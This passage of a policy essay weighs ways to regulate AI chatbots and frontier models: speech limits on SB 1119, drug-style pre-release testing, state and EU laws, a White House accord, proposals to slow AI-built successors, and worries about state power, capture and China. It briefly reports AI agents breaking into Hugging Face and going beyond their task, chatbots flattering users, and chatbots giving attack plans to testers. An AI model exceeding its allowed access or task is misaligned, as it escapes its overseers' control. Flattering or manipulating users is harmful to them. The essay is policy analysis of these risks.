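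A more modest reply is that protection for speech has limits, and some parts of SB 1119 fit within them better than others. Fraud isn't protected, so California can defend a ban on telling children that a chatbot is human. Sales talk gets less protection than political opinion, which makes it easier to defend the rule against asking a child to pay to keep a chatbot friend. The ban on disproportionate flattery is the hardest to defend, because it restricts ordinary, lawful speech based on what it expresses. If a court struck down that ban, the rest could survive, since the law provides that its parts stand separately.

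FIRE is also right that the age rules affect adults, since a company that doesn't check ages has to give everyone the children's limits. The law does let a company change these settings once it knows that a user is an adult, despite FIRE's complaint that adults would be left with settings only a parent could change. The objection then applies to the age check itself, because someone who wants to discuss an illness with a chatbot anonymously may have to show identification or let software estimate her age from her face. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites, but states may keep pornography from children, which isn't true of most of what people tell chatbots.

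Measurement could address part of the complaint about vagueness. Whether one compliment is excessive is a matter of taste, but researchers can measure how often a chatbot takes the user's side across thousands of cases, as Cheng and colleagues did with quarrels from Reddit. A regulator could use a test like this instead of judging individual sentences. The regulator would still be deciding how agreeable a chatbot may be, and a court might object to that too.

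California could instead make companies publish their results on such a test so that parents could compare products. American courts have usually been more tolerant of laws that make sellers state plain facts about what they sell. FIRE warns that disclosure requirements can also unlawfully compel speech, but publishing a score would not restrict what the chatbot says.

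## Rules on testing and AI-run development, and who would hold the power

Laws on disclosure and companion chatbots apply to products people already use, but Harari also wanted a check before release. In his 2023 essay, which Econlib quotes, he called for "an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for new technology", referring to the American agency that decides which medicines companies may sell. By late 2026, some people who run AI companies were asking for more than that, including limits on how fast they may build new models.

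### What drug approval requires

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then usually runs three rounds of human trials. In the first, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people and watch for dangerous side effects. In the second, they try it on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In the third, they assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration then review the data. The company may not sell the drug unless they conclude that it works for a particular condition and that its benefits outweigh its risks, so a drug whose safety remains uncertain stays off the market.

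Congress created this system, Harari's model for acting early, only after people had died. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. It added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. But thalidomide also supports Harari's case for early rules, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, had used the 1938 law to keep the drug off the American market.

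### Where the comparison fails

A tablet has the same ingredients a year after its trials, but a chatbot's developer may retrain it several times under the same name. GPT-4o, for example, became more persuasive between versions, so a trial of the older version would have revealed little about the newer one. Yet requiring a full trial for every change would delay improvements, such as making a chatbot less flattering. The agency partly solves this problem for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can describe the changes it plans to make and how it will test them, and the agency approves this plan along with the device.

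The agency also approves a drug for a particular use. But the same chatbot explains tax forms, comforts widowers and writes campaign leaflets, and it could be safe for one of these uses and harmful for another. Drug regulation has a similar problem, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. But a doctor decides whether the drug suits the patient, and nobody makes that judgment for a chatbot's user.

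Some dangers arise before an AI system is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, so a check at release would not have stopped them.

The hardest problem in testing AI for influence is deciding what to measure. In a drug trial, researchers agree beforehand on an endpoint, the result that will count as success, such as lower blood pressure after 12 weeks. Nobody has agreed on an endpoint for influence. A regulator that limited how far a chatbot may shift opinions would ban the one that talked people out of conspiracy theories. Limiting false claims instead would still allow a chatbot to tell people only the truths that favoured one candidate.

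A regulator could instead look for a slant that no user had asked for. It might run a persuasion trial on a ballot measure, using an ordinary assistant with no instructions to persuade anyone. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many people such a trial needs if it is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

people per group ≈ 16 × (spread of answers / smallest shift to detect)²

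If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, the regulator would need 16 × (25/4)² = 625 people in each group to detect a 4-point shift, which is no more than many drug trials use. To detect a 1-point shift, it would need 10,000 in each group. It would also have to repeat the trial for every political question it cared about and every important new version of the assistant.

Even a clear result would need interpretation. If an assistant correctly tells people that a new stadium will cost twice as much as they thought, support for the stadium will fall even though the assistant isn't slanted. Somebody has to decide what a fair answer would have been, and many people would not want a government employee to do that.

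### The rules that exist in late 2026

No government in the table below requires a developer to win approval before releasing a model.

| Rule | Does it bind companies? | Does it cover influence on people? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Yes, for companies that signed a voluntary code |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | No |
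| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | No |
| White House accord | No | No |

The EU has the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must test them, reduce serious risks to society and report serious incidents. Since August the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

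Of these rules, the EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a test for influence, because companies that signed it agreed to assess harmful manipulation. But the developer does most of the testing and can release the model without waiting for a decision. A company that refused to sign must still assess serious risks to society but can dispute whether manipulation is one of them.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from their models and to report serious incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, by means such as a biological weapon or an AI system escaping its developer's control, so it would not count a chatbot that misled a million voters. New York's law is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report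 an incident, where California usually allows 15 days. Illinois has also passed a law on these models.

A company can publish a safety plan without following it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. He worries that any company could write one document for the law and use another in practice. Anthropic supported the state laws but says in its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency alone is no longer enough.

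The federal government has relied on promises. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most capable models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures.

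The dangers named in the accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems. The text, much of which is quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. For now there is no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so one company's audit may be much tougher than another's. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), but a company that broke it would not be breaking any law.

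AI testing also gets far less money than drug regulation. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, roughly 1/210 of the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. If Congress gave the centre the power to block models, it would still struggle on that budget to run even a few slant trials on top of its security tests.

### Calls to slow down

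In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could go far beyond its task. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

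He proposed a plan with three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon agreed that the industry needed to slow down. The second step needs government help, because some useful kinds of cooperation would be legally difficult for rival companies.

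Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a slowdown can come too early to be useful, which complicates the Window premise. A rule that slows development helps most when researchers know how to use the extra time. This doesn't apply to a rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which would have worked as well in 2023 as now.

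On 30 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) with five principles for a law. The first three are risk assessments, mandatory tests and embedded evaluators. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies or testers they license would carry out the mandatory tests on each model, and that the government could block a model's release or even its use inside the company. The other two principles are a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors and rules on how fast the whole industry may advance.

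The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a company could not use a new model to make later models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A wait after each new model could limit how many a company builds in a year. Suppose a company builds its first model in 120 days, and each later model takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The build times would be 120 days, 80, 53 and so on, and would never total more than 360 days, so in theory the company could build an unlimited number of models within a year. With a 14-day wait after each model, it could finish only four in that time, and with a 75-day wait, only two.

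The example exaggerates the effect, because employees and older models can keep working during the wait. Even without a wait, chip supplies would limit the number of models. The exception for safety research is also difficult to apply, because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and somebody has to decide whether work on it counts as safety research.

Other proposals go further than Amodei's. Kornbluh describes one from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI from building its own successors, and another from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require the largest developers to keep a working off switch. None of these is likely to become law soon. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of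 both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate, since they had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

### What the companies have done without a law

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's behaviour. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay.

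These pauses show that developers can still stop their systems, but also that developers decide when to start again. The pauses didn't stop the industry as a whole. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Anthropic also kept announcing more powerful models after its September call.

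Punto Informatico also reports that six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October, on terms similar to those for Anthropic's employees. thezvi doubts that evaluators have received everything the companies promised. Even a company with no misconduct to hide has trade secrets to protect, and letting outsiders see everything is expensive and inconvenient.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI did not say who would enforce this. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* connects the plan to a 22 November essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for shared measures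 of progress.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. All developers could report it if they used the same text. But it would be a poor guide to how much a model can influence people, since researchers in the British persuasion trials made a small model as persuasive as a much larger one.

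### The objection from state power

Pierre Lemieux, who wrote the Econlib reply to Harari, takes the danger of manipulation seriously but thinks government control of AI would be worse. He argues that a government with that control will not protect people from the robots and may end up "unleashing the robots against disobedient individuals". He would leave AI free so that individuals, companies and decentralised governments could share it.

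An American case from June 2026 shows why people might distrust officials with this power. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The concerns may have been real, but users had no way to judge. An agency that approved every model could similarly cite safety to delay one whose answers embarrassed the president.

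The objection is much stronger against a power to block models than against a law that makes chatbots disclose that they are AI, which gives officials little to abuse. Amodei's proposal tries to reduce the danger by setting a fixed procedure for blocking decisions, so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling officials, which overlooks this procedure. But the procedure would protect people only if somebody independent could enforce it, and the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies.

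Even if AI were left unregulated, governments could still buy it. The same Council on Foreign Relations article cites reports that Anthropic placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to support offensive cyber operations. Someone who shares Lemieux's fear therefore has a reason to want laws on how governments use AI. The EU's AI Act has some such rules, including a ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.

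### Rules that companies write for themselves

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Critics on the left and right expect this with AI. On the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On the right, City Journal warns of capture by whoever has "the deepest pockets".

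They have some evidence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Companies can also gain from rules that burden them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that makes $20 billion, but 40% for one that makes $50 million. Le Pogam thinks the big developers would use such rules to shut out competitors. A revenue threshold, like the $500 million one for the heaviest duties in California's law, prevents much of this, since the smaller company would have few duties until its revenue had grown tenfold.

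A company's support for a rule doesn't prove the rule is bad. Seat-belt makers, for example, were right to support seat-belt laws. Amodei has also taken positions that could cost his company money. In passages thezvi quotes, he argues that obeying a federal AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should usually be free to pass stricter laws.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November list was similar, and neither list includes persuasion, flattery or emotional dependence. He may sincerely believe that weapons and uncontrolled systems could kill more people. But flattery and attachment also keep customers coming back, so a law based on these lists would not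 cover some of what may be AI companies' most profitable behaviour.

One protection against capture is to stop companies from choosing their own testers. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks picked and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and those agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Kornbluh describes a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs under which the government would assign the testers. This would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient one, but it would give officials more power, which Lemieux fears.

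### The objection from competition with China

Many opponents of a slowdown say that if America slows down alone, China will take the lead. Anthropic makes part of this case in an essay about 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape its rules, and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power.

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. But they may slow down too. Kornbluh reports that Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models, and a laboratory that depends on copying will progress more slowly when it has less to copy.

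Amodei's reply is to slow China as well, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping Chinese companies from renting American data centres and preventing them from copying models. This could protect the lead during a slowdown, but it makes a joint agreement harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described his September plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

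Harari replied in 2023 that releasing AI without regulation would itself weaken democracies, because it would cause social chaos that helps autocrats. This is a good answer about chatbots and public debate, since making campaign bots identify themselves doesn't leave a country weaker than China. But it doesn't answer the objection to a speed limit on research, because a democracy could have healthy debates and still fall behind in cyber weapons.

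China may also have its own reasons for caution. It limited emotionally manipulative chatbots for adults when most American states had not, so it does not treat every rule on AI as a handicap. Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, asks in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) whether an authoritarian government would really want AI that nobody can control. Harari's argument that dictatorships are easier for an algorithm to take over is a reason to think it wouldn't. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents. The hotline may help each side learn whether the other is worried about the same things, though it is far from an agreement to slow down.

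### Self-regulation, lawsuits and independent oversight

Each objection favours a different way of holding developers to account.

| | Danger of abuse by the state | Danger of capture | Cost in competition with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Low, since officials gain no formal power | High, since companies write the rules | Low, since companies can drop costly promises |
| Liability under existing law | Fairly low, since courts decide after somebody sues | Moderate, since companies may lobby for immunity | Moderate, since large awards may delay releases |
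| Independent oversight | High if overseers can block models, lower if they can only publish findings | Depends on who chooses and pays them | High if they can delay training, otherwise low |

City Journal prefers self-regulation, arguing that AI changes too fast for lawmakers and that people in the industry understand it better. It points to FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. But most brokerages that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, whereas a company can leave the White House accord without losing the right to sell anything.

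Amodei also thinks self-regulation can't be enough, because one company that breaks the agreed rules could endanger the public even if all the others follow them. According to Kornbluh, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in November that its staff had tested Grok, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT by posing as attackers. The chatbots gave them plans that could have worked, both for attacking the electricity grid and for setting off a bomb. All four developers had signed the accord, though the tests may have taken place before they signed.

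Liability avoids some of these problems. A family can sue over a dangerous answer without waiting for a company to volunteer or an agency to act, and an American court can usually hear a claim against a foreign company that sells a chatbot in the United States. The Beyer-Jacobs bill would make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. But lawsuits would do little about damage to public debate.

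Independent oversight suits that kind of harm better, because an overseer can look for a pattern across thousands of conversations. The overseer would not need the power to block a model. If independent researchers ran slant trials and published the results, journalists could report them and users could switch to another assistant, and no official would decide what a chatbot may say. The researchers would need a legal right of access, since a company with a slanted product has a strong reason to refuse them. Some people would keep using the slanted assistant even after reading the results, because they liked its answers or did not believe the researchers.
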